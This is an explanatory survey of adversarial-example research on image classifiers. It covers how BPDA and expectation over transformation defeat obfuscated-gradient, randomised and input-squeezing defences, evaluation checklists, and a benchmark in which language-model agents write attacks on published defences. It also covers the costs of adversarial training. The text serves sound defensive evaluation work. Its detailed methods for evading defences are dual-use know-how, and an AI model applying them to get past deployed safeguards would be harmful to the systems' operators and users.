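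### Backward-pass approximation (BPDA)

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, deals with steps that have no usable slope. Many defences first clean the image with a function g and then give the result to an ordinary classifier f. The cleaned image resembles the original, so g(x) ≈ x. The attack works as follows:

1. Run the image x through the real g and then through f, and compute the loss.
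2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to the cleaned image g(x), and use it as if it were the slope with respect to x.
3. Change x by a small step, as in PGD, and project it back into the budget.
4. Repeat, usually for more rounds than PGD would need, because each slope is only approximately right.

In the second step, the attacker treats g as a function that leaves its input unchanged, which has a slope of 1. Against the rounding defence, the attack then pushes every value in the useful direction, and those close enough to a threshold cross it. If g changes its input too much for this approximation, the attacker chooses another smooth function that behaves like g. The attacker uses the substitute only to calculate slopes, because when Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the network's output, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

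One of their targets was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of bits. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers' own attack left the model with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 0%. The same method defeated JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction on ImageNet.

### Expectation over transformation

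A defence may crop, resize or add noise to each image at random. A gradient computed for one random crop may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation averages many such gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is a random transformation and t₁ to tₙ are n separate draws. In practice the attacker does the following:

1. Draw several transformations, for example ten.
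2. For each one, compute the slope of the loss with respect to the original image.
3. Average the slopes, take one step and project the image back into the budget.
4. Draw new transformations for the next round.

Averaging the slope over n random draws tends to cancel the parts that differ between draws and keeps the parts they share. The random error is proportional to 1/√n, so averaging 100 draws gives one-tenth the error of a single draw. If a component is both random and impossible to differentiate, the attacker can combine averaging with BPDA.

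A large number of random possibilities gives a defence little protection. One defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet pictures, with 12,528 possible combinations of size and position, and its developers considered an attack across so many combinations computationally impossible. The classifier's accuracy was 32.8% under the developers' strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. The classifier has to recognise a cat at almost any size and position, so a change that misleads it in a modest sample of combinations usually misleads it in the rest.

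When a defence involves a long chain of computation, an attacker can change the variable over which the attack searches. For example, if a cleaning step projects every image onto a certain set, the attacker can search within that set. The cleaning step doesn't change images already in the set, so the attacker doesn't need its gradient.

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted all nine in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks completely defeated six of these and succeeded in 45% of attempts against the seventh. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, and their claims held up.

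### The checklist as a set of tests

Many items on the 2019 checklist compare one attack with another. The results of a perfect attack would satisfy certain logical relations, so if the measured results violate one, the attack is faulty. A tester can therefore find mistakes without knowing how robust the model is.

| Expected result | Reason | Likely cause if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A larger budget never helps the defender | Every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one | Badly chosen attack settings |
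| With no limit on the budget, every attack succeeds | The attacker can substitute a picture of another class | A programming error or no usable slope |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | An attacker who knows everything can also run the black-box attack | Gradient masking |
| Many small steps beat one large step | Repeated measurement of the slope should improve the search | A step size that is too large, or a search stuck on a low peak |
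| Random noise finds no adversarial example that the gradient attack missed | A guided search should beat a blind one | Gradient masking |
| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | A search that has converged has nothing left to find | An attack that stopped too early |

Carlini and colleagues recommend making these comparisons image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. As a rough guide, they say that with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although one defence took a million steps to attack. A black-box attack may need more than 100,000 queries. Ten random starting points are usually enough.

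The choice of attacks matters as much as their settings. FGSM should never be the only attack, since a network can learn to resist its single step while remaining vulnerable to other attacks. Running several almost identical attacks adds little. A transfer attack from an undefended version of the same network is more informative, because it does not use the defended network's misleading gradients. Gradient-free attacks also avoid these gradients, but they work poorly against randomised models, so their failure there is weak evidence of robustness.

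Carlini and colleagues warn that the checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, did not. The warning was justified by how researchers had used an earlier list, the five signs of obfuscated gradients from Athalye and colleagues, which match the first five rows of the table. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that these signs might not cover every case, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat their absence as sufficient proof that a defence was not masking gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue that the signs cannot settle the question, and were mainly concerned with networks that inject random noise.

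### Testing redundant defences

A test of a redundant defence must attack the whole system, from the input to the final decision. Suppose a system compares three networks and accepts a label only if all three agree. A perturbation computed on one network may leave the other two unaffected, but that shows only that this perturbation transfers badly. To attack all three together, the attacker can choose a wrong label, compute the Carlini-Wagner penalty for each network with κ = 0, and minimise the sum. No penalty can be negative, so the sum reaches zero only when the target label scores at least as high as every other label in all three networks. Like rounding, a majority vote has no useful slope, so the attacker can average the networks' scores when computing slopes and still use the real vote to check for success.

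If the system draws random crops or picks networks at random, the attack has to average over those choices. Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing the random choice and attacking again. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it, and the tester needs to correct that before drawing conclusions. Once the attack works, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and see how much the success rate falls.

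Testers should also remove a defence's parts one at a time. Suppose a defence combines a blur filter, an ensemble and a detector, and has a measured robust accuracy of 60%. If the blur filter alone reaches 58%, either the ensemble and the detector add almost nothing, or the filter is masking the gradient and all the figures are too high. Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing every component meant to provide security and attacking what is left. If the remainder still appears robust, an incidental component is probably interfering with the attack.

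For systems that can abstain, Carlini et al. recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of attacks rejected against the share of clean images rejected at every rejection threshold. A detector might catch 90% of attacks when it is allowed to reject 20% of clean images, but only 40% when it is allowed to reject 1%. Even at 1%, a camera system that classifies ten images a second would reject a clean one about every ten seconds. The attacks used to plot the curve must also try to evade the detector, or the curve will overstate how many attacks the detector catches.

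### Thirteen defences in 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether better testing habits had produced better defences. By their count, almost no defences had faced adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, including ensembles, detectors and methods that transform the input. They selected them before knowing the results, and each had to illustrate a different idea.

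For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down possible weaknesses, built an attack and revised it as they learned more. They defeated all thirteen defences, and reduced accuracy for most of them to that of a network without the defence. Each defence's developers acknowledged that the attack worked, except for one team that did not reply.

The attacks used only known techniques, so the problem lay in how the original teams had applied them. Many had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence. Others had chosen an objective that an optimiser could fully maximise without producing an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent on the whole defence and adding complexity only when that fails.

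The result confirms that following the 2019 advice in form is not enough. It does not establish what share of all defences fail, since the thirteen were not a random sample. Even if they had been, thirteen failures in a row would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about one defence in five withstanding attack. Carlini took part in the 2018 study, the 2019 guidance and the 2020 attacks, so the three are not independent. However, the attacks are easy to verify because the team released its code.

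### A unit test for attacks

The 2019 checklist suggests trying a new attack on a deliberately broken model. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a standard procedure and compares it to a software unit test, which checks one component on a case with a known answer.

The tester keeps every layer of the defended network except the last. They sample many slightly altered copies of one test image from well inside the perturbation budget and some from its outer edge, then train a new final layer to separate the two groups without error. The resulting two-class network gives the original image one label and the edge samples the other. Because the edge samples lie within the budget, they are adversarial examples by construction. The tester runs the original attack on this network and repeats the procedure for other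 images. An attack fails the test if it finds an adversarial example for fewer than 95% of the images. To measure how hard the test was, the tester also runs a random search with about as many queries. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, a high score is only weak evidence that the attack works.

The test has two versions for systems with a detector. In the regular test, the detector accepts the planted examples. In the inverted test, it rejects them, and the attack has to find an image that triggers the detector. An attack that ignores the detector may do well on one test but should not pass both.

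Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences. All thirteen evaluations turned out to be too weak, and the test flagged eleven of them. Nine of those results were retrospective, because published attacks, some by Zimmermann's co-authors, had already broken the defences. The other two were real predictions. In one of these two evaluations, the attack found a planted example on only 4% of images because certain layers kept changing their behaviour while it ran. After that error was corrected and the number of steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test with a perfect score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. In the other evaluation, the attack had ignored the defence's detector. A replacement that also tried to avoid detection reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

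The two misses show the limits of the method. One team had attacked the label its network predicted instead of the correct label, so the attack sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test cannot expose this error, because its two-class network always labels the original image correctly. For the other defence, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy. An attack that fails the test can also still work. Four of the improved attacks broke their targets but scored below 95%, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

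### Automating the evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. In March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this with *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark for language-model agents that write and run their own code. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agents have to produce altered images within a standard budget, and a defence counts as broken if its accuracy on them falls below half its clean accuracy.

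The agents worked in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then extend it to PGD. The most successful agent on the published defences, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, respectively. More attempts failed at the first stage than at any other, because the agent struggled with messy research code. Others failed because the agent could not find a good substitute for a non-differentiable step, as BPDA requires. When the gradients were misleading, the agent never found the right correction.

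The conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the exercises, and several agents together broke 37% and 87%. The models might have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, but in the earlier experiments, giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success. These results contradict the strict claim that automation is impossible, although the agents failed to break most of the published defences. The figures are probably out of date, since they describe models from 2025 or earlier.

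Mistakes in handling randomness persist in recent evaluations. One example is diffusion purification, a defence that uses an image-generating model to clean each picture before classification. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review combined with automated testing, reports, citing Kassis and colleagues, that this defence's robustness collapses once the attacker computes the gradient correctly and samples the randomness properly, even if the system takes a majority vote over several runs. Earlier tests used too few random draws and only approximate gradients. Approximations such as BPDA can therefore make a defence look too strong when an exact gradient is available. *Auto-ART* recommends at least 50 draws.

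*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applied both BPDA and expectation over transformation to images of online-shop pages prepared for AI agents. Against an attack that did not take the defence into account, JPEG compression gave a robust accuracy of 40.0% and added random noise gave 39.6%. Adaptive attacks reduced these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%. The sample was only 60 pages, but the drops are much larger than the reported uncertainty. The attack on the noise defence averaged over just two draws per step, so a more thorough attack might reduce its accuracy further.

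## Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training means training a network on images that an attack has altered, paired with their correct labels. Both defences that withstood the 2018 attacks by Athalye and colleagues used it, and it is still the standard method. A redundant defence therefore has to outperform a single adversarially trained network, or improve a system built from such networks.

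### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues looked instead for the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss, the first of the two measures of robustness in the 2019 guidance:

min over θ of E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains it. If the true maximum loss for an image is low, no permitted change can fool the network on that image. PGD only estimates this maximum, so a low loss during training is evidence of robustness but not proof.

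For a linear classifier, the maximum has an exact formula. The worst change lowers the correct class's lead by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which was 4.8 in the earlier example with 3,072 weights. Adversarial training then pushes every training image to the correct side of the boundary by more than that amount, which it can do by increasing the lead or by shrinking weights that contribute little to it.

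Deep networks have no such formula. With the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues, one training step works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images and their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within 8 brightness steps of the original.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of 2 brightness steps each, to raise the loss.
4. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss for the weights, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
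5. Discard the altered images and take the next batch.

Adversarial training has to compute a new perturbation each time it reuses a picture, because the weights have changed since the last time. Each batch takes seven gradient computations for the pixels and one for the weights, so training needs roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

The fourth step treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition quite holds, because the ReLU has a kink and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

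They also found that the success of adversarial training depends on network size. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Networks trained against FGSM with a large perturbation budget overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD.

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of their wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20-step PGD. AutoAttack, released three years later, lowered that only to 44.04%, according to an early edition of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks where an ordinarily trained network scores zero.

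Mądry and colleagues also attacked their adversarially trained network with perturbations computed on separately trained copies. The network was 86.0% accurate when they ran seven-step PGD on an ordinarily trained copy, and 64.2% accurate when the copy was adversarially trained. Running the same attack directly on the network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Adversarial training thus protected well against perturbations from ordinary networks, but two adversarially trained networks still shared many weaknesses.

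### Why robustness needs more data

A robust network can memorise its training set. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 that withstood PGD attacks on nearly every training image but on only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness.

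They explained the gap with a simple model of data. Suppose an image has 3,072 values. In class A, each value averages +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern. In class B, all the signs are reversed. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 in each value hides the pattern. A learner sees one example of class A and uses its values as the weights of a linear classifier. A new image of class A then scores 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 940, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than one image in a thousand.

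An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.5 lowers the score by about 5,060, and the classifier gets about 98% of images wrong. The drop is this large because the learned weights, though mostly noise, are large, and the attacker can exploit all of them. If the learner averages 16 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks to a quarter. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 1,790, and almost every answer stays correct.

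Schmidt and colleagues proved the general version. When each image has d values and the noise is just weak enough for one example to give good clean accuracy, robust accuracy requires at least on the order of ε²√d examples, apart from a logarithmic factor. This lower bound holds for every learning method. Their proof also shows that, with too few examples, a single perturbation per class causes errors in the classifiers produced by all learning methods. Within this model, an ensemble of very different designs trained on the same small dataset would share the weakness.

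This result depends on the data, and real images are not Gaussian noise around a fixed pattern. Schmidt and colleagues showed that when every value is −1 or +1, rounding to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness as well. A rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness on MNIST, whose digits are almost black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

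Extra training examples are needed because the model must be correct even under the worst-case perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs learning problems in which allowing errors on a small share of perturbations reduces the number of examples needed to that of ordinary training. That may be acceptable for accidental disturbances, but an attacker will search for the perturbations that still cause errors.

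### Extra and generated images

Researchers responded by adding training images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists several versions of WideResNet-70-16, an architecture with 70 layers and 16 times the usual number of filters. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
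| CIFAR-10 and additional images (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| CIFAR-10 and images from better generators (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The two networks from 2020 give the clearest comparison because they come from the same paper. Training on more images raised robust accuracy by almost nine percentage points and clean accuracy by almost six. The later gains also reflect changes in the training method. A larger network from 2024 used 300 million generated images, 6,000 for each of the 50,000 real ones, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data, so a model not labelled as using extra data may still have trained on far more than the original dataset.

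Extra training images change the weights before the system is used, and each can add information about what a cat looks like. Data redundancy at run time, such as taking ten crops of one camera image, adds no independent evidence because the crops all share the attacker's perturbation. Averaging 16 examples worked in the Gaussian model because their noise was independent.

### The loss of clean accuracy

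Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of a comparable ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. It subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary model from that of each robust model, using four ordinary models in turn: the best on a public leaderboard, a typical one from that leaderboard, the best available in the year the robust model appeared, and one with the same or a similar architecture.

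| Setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model (points) | Gap to matched architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

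The gap to the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust one. It overstates the effect of adversarial training, since the best ordinary models often have stronger architectures. The matched comparison is closer to that effect, but 94 of its 184 matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap narrows to 13.96 points, based on ten models. Under the same restriction, the CIFAR-10 gap at 8/255 is 7.92 points, close to the 7.9-point loss that Mądry and colleagues found on a single architecture. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources with different training recipes, so the study is not a controlled experiment. The gap probably understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training where a robust model trained on extra images and its ordinary counterpart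 did not.

Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation limit of 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. The robust model therefore makes about 640 errors on the 10,000 unaltered test images, compared with about 50 for the ordinary model.

The figure of 75.28% for MeanSparse is too high. MeanSparse takes the network trained with 300 million generated images and adds a step that suppresses small variations in its internal values. In April 2026, RobustBench listed its best-known robust accuracy as 73.10%, measured with an attack that used BPDA to get past the added step. That is slightly below the 73.71% of the original network, which ranked first and had a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Adding the same step to a CIFAR-100 network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%, but an attack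 adapted to the step brought it down to 42.25%, again below the original network. According to Bunzel, the newest models on RobustBench date from 2024.

Adaptive attacks are therefore necessary even on this leaderboard, although RobustBench accepts only defences that have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at run time. Those conditions exclude many redundancy defences, such as random crops, so the results reported for these defences are rarely comparable with the leaderboard's. One accepted model, MixedNUTS, does combine two networks, one robust and one ordinary. It recovers some of the lost clean accuracy, reaching 95.19%, but its robust accuracy of 69.71% is about four points below the leader's.

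### Other norms, budgets and kinds of change

Adversarial training constrains the network's behaviour only for perturbations within the budget used in training. On MNIST, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network dropped sharply when perturbations went just beyond its training budget of 0.3.

Different norms allow different changes. For example, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to shift by 127 brightness steps. An L∞ budget of 8/255 forbids this, so training on that budget never includes such a change. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, concludes that PGD training mainly protects against the kinds of attack used in training.

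Training on several kinds of attack together helps less than one might expect. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared such methods on CIFAR-100, using an L∞ attack and an attack that shifts colours across the whole image. One method kept 25.5% accuracy under the L∞ attack, as much as training on that attack alone, but only 2.9% under the colour attack. Another kept 30.3% under the colour attack and 4.7% under the L∞ attack. The paper's own method, which sorts inputs by the type of attack and processes each type differently, reached 37.4% under the colour attack and 13.6% under the L∞ attack.

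Xie and colleagues explain the conflict with gradients. To ignore colour shifts, a network's gradient must have no component along the colour directions, but it still needs a certain component along some useful direction to recognise the class. If the useful direction lies at 45 degrees to a colour direction, a gradient with no colour component must be about 1.4 times as long to produce the same response, so small pixel changes raise the loss more. The argument covers only very small changes, but it fits the measured trade-off.

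Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy under natural disturbances such as fog. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, while three networks trained for L∞ robustness managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training improves average accuracy across the full set of corruptions. For a car's camera, though, that average would hide a serious weakness in fog.

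### Robust networks and human categories

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks categorize images more as people do. This might be expected, because robust networks ignore changes that people ignore. The study used four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. With an image generator and a gradient-free search, the researchers made 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, so that one might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

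Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers still matched people only about 50% of the time on pictures where all ten people agreed.

This result follows partly from the design, because two classifiers that give opposite answers must average exactly 50% agreement with people. Each classifier could still score above or below 50%. In simulations where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement. In the experiment, people did not consistently side with any of the four classifiers.

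In a fairer comparison, seventeen other robust models that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants significantly more often. The pictures were still selected to divide robust classifiers, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary photographs. The results also do not contradict the models' robust accuracy, because the pictures lie outside the small regions around natural images that adversarial training covers.

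## Checking several versions of the same image

Data redundancy leaves the network as it is and gives it several versions of each picture. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make copies of the image, for example shifted, rotated, cropped, compressed or with fewer colours.
2. Classify each copy, usually with the same network.
3. Average the scores or take a majority vote, or measure how much the answers differ.
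4. Output the combined label, or abstain if the difference exceeds a threshold.

If five altered copies of a picture get the labels cat, cat, dog, cat and frog, a majority vote returns "cat", while a rule that requires agreement gives no label. The idea is that a perturbation depends on exact pixel values and positions, so it should fail on some of the copies, whereas an unperturbed picture of a cat should be labelled "cat" in all of them.

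### Rotated digits

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tried this on handwritten digits. They work on safety-critical electronics and were concerned that most classifiers have no "don't know" output, so every mistake reaches the rest of the system as an ordinary label. Classifying a second version of the image might correct some of these mistakes, or at least expose them by producing two different labels.

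Doran and Reif trained a small convolutional network, with one-bit weights and activations, on the 60,000 MNIST training images. It misclassified 0.42% of the 10,000 test digits, including 11 images of the digit 8. They then classified each of these 8s at every one-degree step of a full rotation. The network recognised each at some angles, and 10 of the 11 at about 340 degrees, a tilt of 20 degrees. If the network already recognised an 8, rotating it by up to 10 degrees either way generally made no difference.

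This is weaker evidence for redundancy than it sounds. With 360 attempts, a program that guessed digits at random would almost certainly answer "8" at least once. The result at 340 degrees is harder to dismiss, but that angle was the best of 360 tried on 11 images. Doran and Reif knew the right answer in advance and tested no rule for choosing among the 360 labels, so the experiment doesn't give an error rate or a false-alarm rate for a working system. The digit 8 also suits rotation unusually well because it looks much the same upside down, while a 6 turns into a 9.

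The experiment also had no attacker. The 11 images were natural errors, and nothing pushed their rotated copies towards the same wrong label. An attacker who knows that the system rotates the image can look for a perturbation that works at every angle it uses.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used the comparison of copies to detect attacks. They argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that this gives attackers unnecessary room. Their "squeezers" remove some of the detail:

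- Colour-depth reduction rounds each value to one of a few levels. With one bit, every value becomes 0 or 1, so a change from 0.10 to 0.40 disappears.
- A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window. This removes isolated bright or dark dots but keeps edges.
- Non-local means finds similar patches in a wider area of the image and replaces each patch with their average.

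The detector classifies the original and each squeezed copy, then compares each copy's probabilities with the original's using the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the network gives the original image probabilities of 0.05 for "cat" and 0.95 for "dog", and gives a squeezed copy 0.90 and 0.10. The distance is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70, out of a possible 2. The detector rejects the image if the largest distance between the original and any squeezed copy exceeds a threshold.

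Xu and colleagues set each threshold so that no more than 5% of the clean images used for tuning exceeded it. This required no examples of attacks and no retraining of the network. They then measured detection rates on new images, using up to eleven attacks designed without knowledge of the squeezers.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Clean images rejected | Successful attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
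| MNIST | 1-bit depth, median filter | 0.0029 | 3.98% | 98.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit depth, median filter, non-local means | 1.1402 | 4.93% | 84.53% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit depth, median filter, non-local means | 1.2128 | 8.33% | 85.94% |

The averages combine very different detection rates for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, six of the eleven attacks were versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and the detector caught 98% to 100% of those. It caught 55% of successful images from the basic iterative method, a forerunner of PGD, which here changed each value by only about two brightness steps. It caught 21% from FGSM, which changed each value by about four. Each figure comes from fewer than 100 images, but attacks well within the usual budget of 8/255 got past the detector even though the attacker didn't know about it. Xu and colleagues suspected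 that these two attacks make perturbations too large for the squeezers to undo, but on CIFAR-10 the basic iterative method made smaller changes, in both the L2 and L∞ norms, than several attacks that the detector caught almost every time.

The high thresholds for colour images also let some altered images go undetected. Suppose the network gives an altered picture of a cat a probability of 0.95 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat", and gives the squeezed copy 0.40 for "dog" and 0.60 for "cat". The distance is 1.10, which is below the CIFAR-10 detector's threshold, so the detector accepts the image as a dog even though the network labels the squeezed copy "cat".

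### Evading the squeezing detector

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, built an attack for an early version of the detector. They ran two copies of the network, one on the image and one on its median-filtered version, and followed the gradients of both. They left out colour-depth reduction because it has no usable gradient. At each step they checked whether the detector, with all its squeezers, would accept the current image, and they restarted the search from several random points.

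The attack succeeded on every image tried, in samples of up to 100 per dataset. On MNIST, the average L2 change was 4.76, which is 23% more than the attack needed against colour-depth reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.601, compared with 0.214 for an undefended network. The altered CIFAR-10 images had an average distance score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for clean images, so the detector's measure rated them as less suspicious on average.

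Against colour-depth reduction alone, the CIFAR-10 attack needed an average change of 0.945, which is oddly more than it needed against the full detector. An image that defeats the full detector will almost always defeat that one squeezer too, so the smallest perturbation that defeats the squeezer cannot be much larger than the smallest that defeats the detector. The search against the single squeezer must have missed smaller perturbations, so 0.945 overstates the protection the squeezer offers by itself.

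Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their final MNIST detector, whose threshold was about a hundred times stricter than the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had used. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success, and on 24% when the target was the label with the lowest predicted probability. Many of the altered digits were barely recognisable. When Xu and colleagues clipped every change to at most 0.3, the success rate fell to 1% or less.

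The low success rate is plausible for MNIST because most of its pixels are close to black or white, and a pixel that starts below 0.2 cannot cross the rounding threshold of 0.5 with a change of 0.3. Rounding gave Schmidt and colleagues no such benefit on CIFAR-10, where colour values are spread over the whole range. Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because they had no version of the non-local means filter that worked with the attack code.

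They also made the rounding threshold random, which cut the rate at which attacks produced any wrong label from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimised against three thresholds at once (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) raised it again to about 47%, though with larger perturbations.

An attacker does not need to know about the detector to evade it. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used standard attacks with stronger settings against the final MNIST and CIFAR-10 detectors, at their original thresholds. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, they raised κ, the margin by which the wrong label's score must exceed every other label's score.

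| κ (CIFAR-10, any wrong label) | Attacks that evaded the detector | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.274 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.712 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.416 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.827 |

Xu and colleagues had used a margin of 10. A larger margin moves the image farther past the decision boundary, so squeezing no longer brings it back, but the perturbation can be up to ten times as large. An iterative version of FGSM also evaded the CIFAR-10 detector every time, with changes of about 18 brightness steps. Sharma and Chen judged the altered CIFAR-10 pictures only minimally distorted, but the same attack left clearly visible marks on MNIST digits. Many of these perturbations exceed the budgets in common use, so the results do not show how well the detector would work within 8/255, but they do show that its high detection rates depended on attacks that stopped just past the boundary.

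### Random crops, patches and denoising

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, wanted to recover the correct label instead of rejecting the image. They tested five transformations on ImageNet. Two were JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction. The other three involve random choices:

- Cropping takes 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels from an image of 224 × 224, enlarges them and averages the 30 predictions.
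- Total variance minimisation discards about half of the pixel values at random and fills in the simplest image that fits the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 × 5 pixels. For each patch, it looks in a store of a million clean patches and picks one of the most similar.

In the main test by Guo and colleagues, the attacker knew the network's weights but not the defence. A standard network that classified 76% of clean images correctly got almost none of the attacked ones right. Averaging predictions over random crops brought accuracy back to between 40% and 60%, and the other two random methods brought it back to between 30% and 40%. Guo and colleagues expected the defences to be hard to circumvent because the best of them were random and had no usable gradient.

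Athalye and colleagues circumvented all five defences. They averaged gradients over many random crops (expectation over transformation), used BPDA for compression and colour-depth reduction, and combined the two for total variance minimisation and quilting. In quilting, the network receives only pixels from clean images, so none of the attacker's changes reach it directly. But the altered image determines which patches the program picks, and with a million patches available, an attacker can steer the selection towards a picture that the network misclassifies.

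Adding more randomness did not solve the problem. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff and colleagues, 2019) applied a random selection of many transformations in random order, and reported much higher robust accuracy on ImageNet than earlier defences of this kind. Sitawarin and colleagues re-evaluated the approach in 2022 and found that the BPDA attack in the original tests was too weak. Their stronger attack defeated a carefully tuned version of the defence on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

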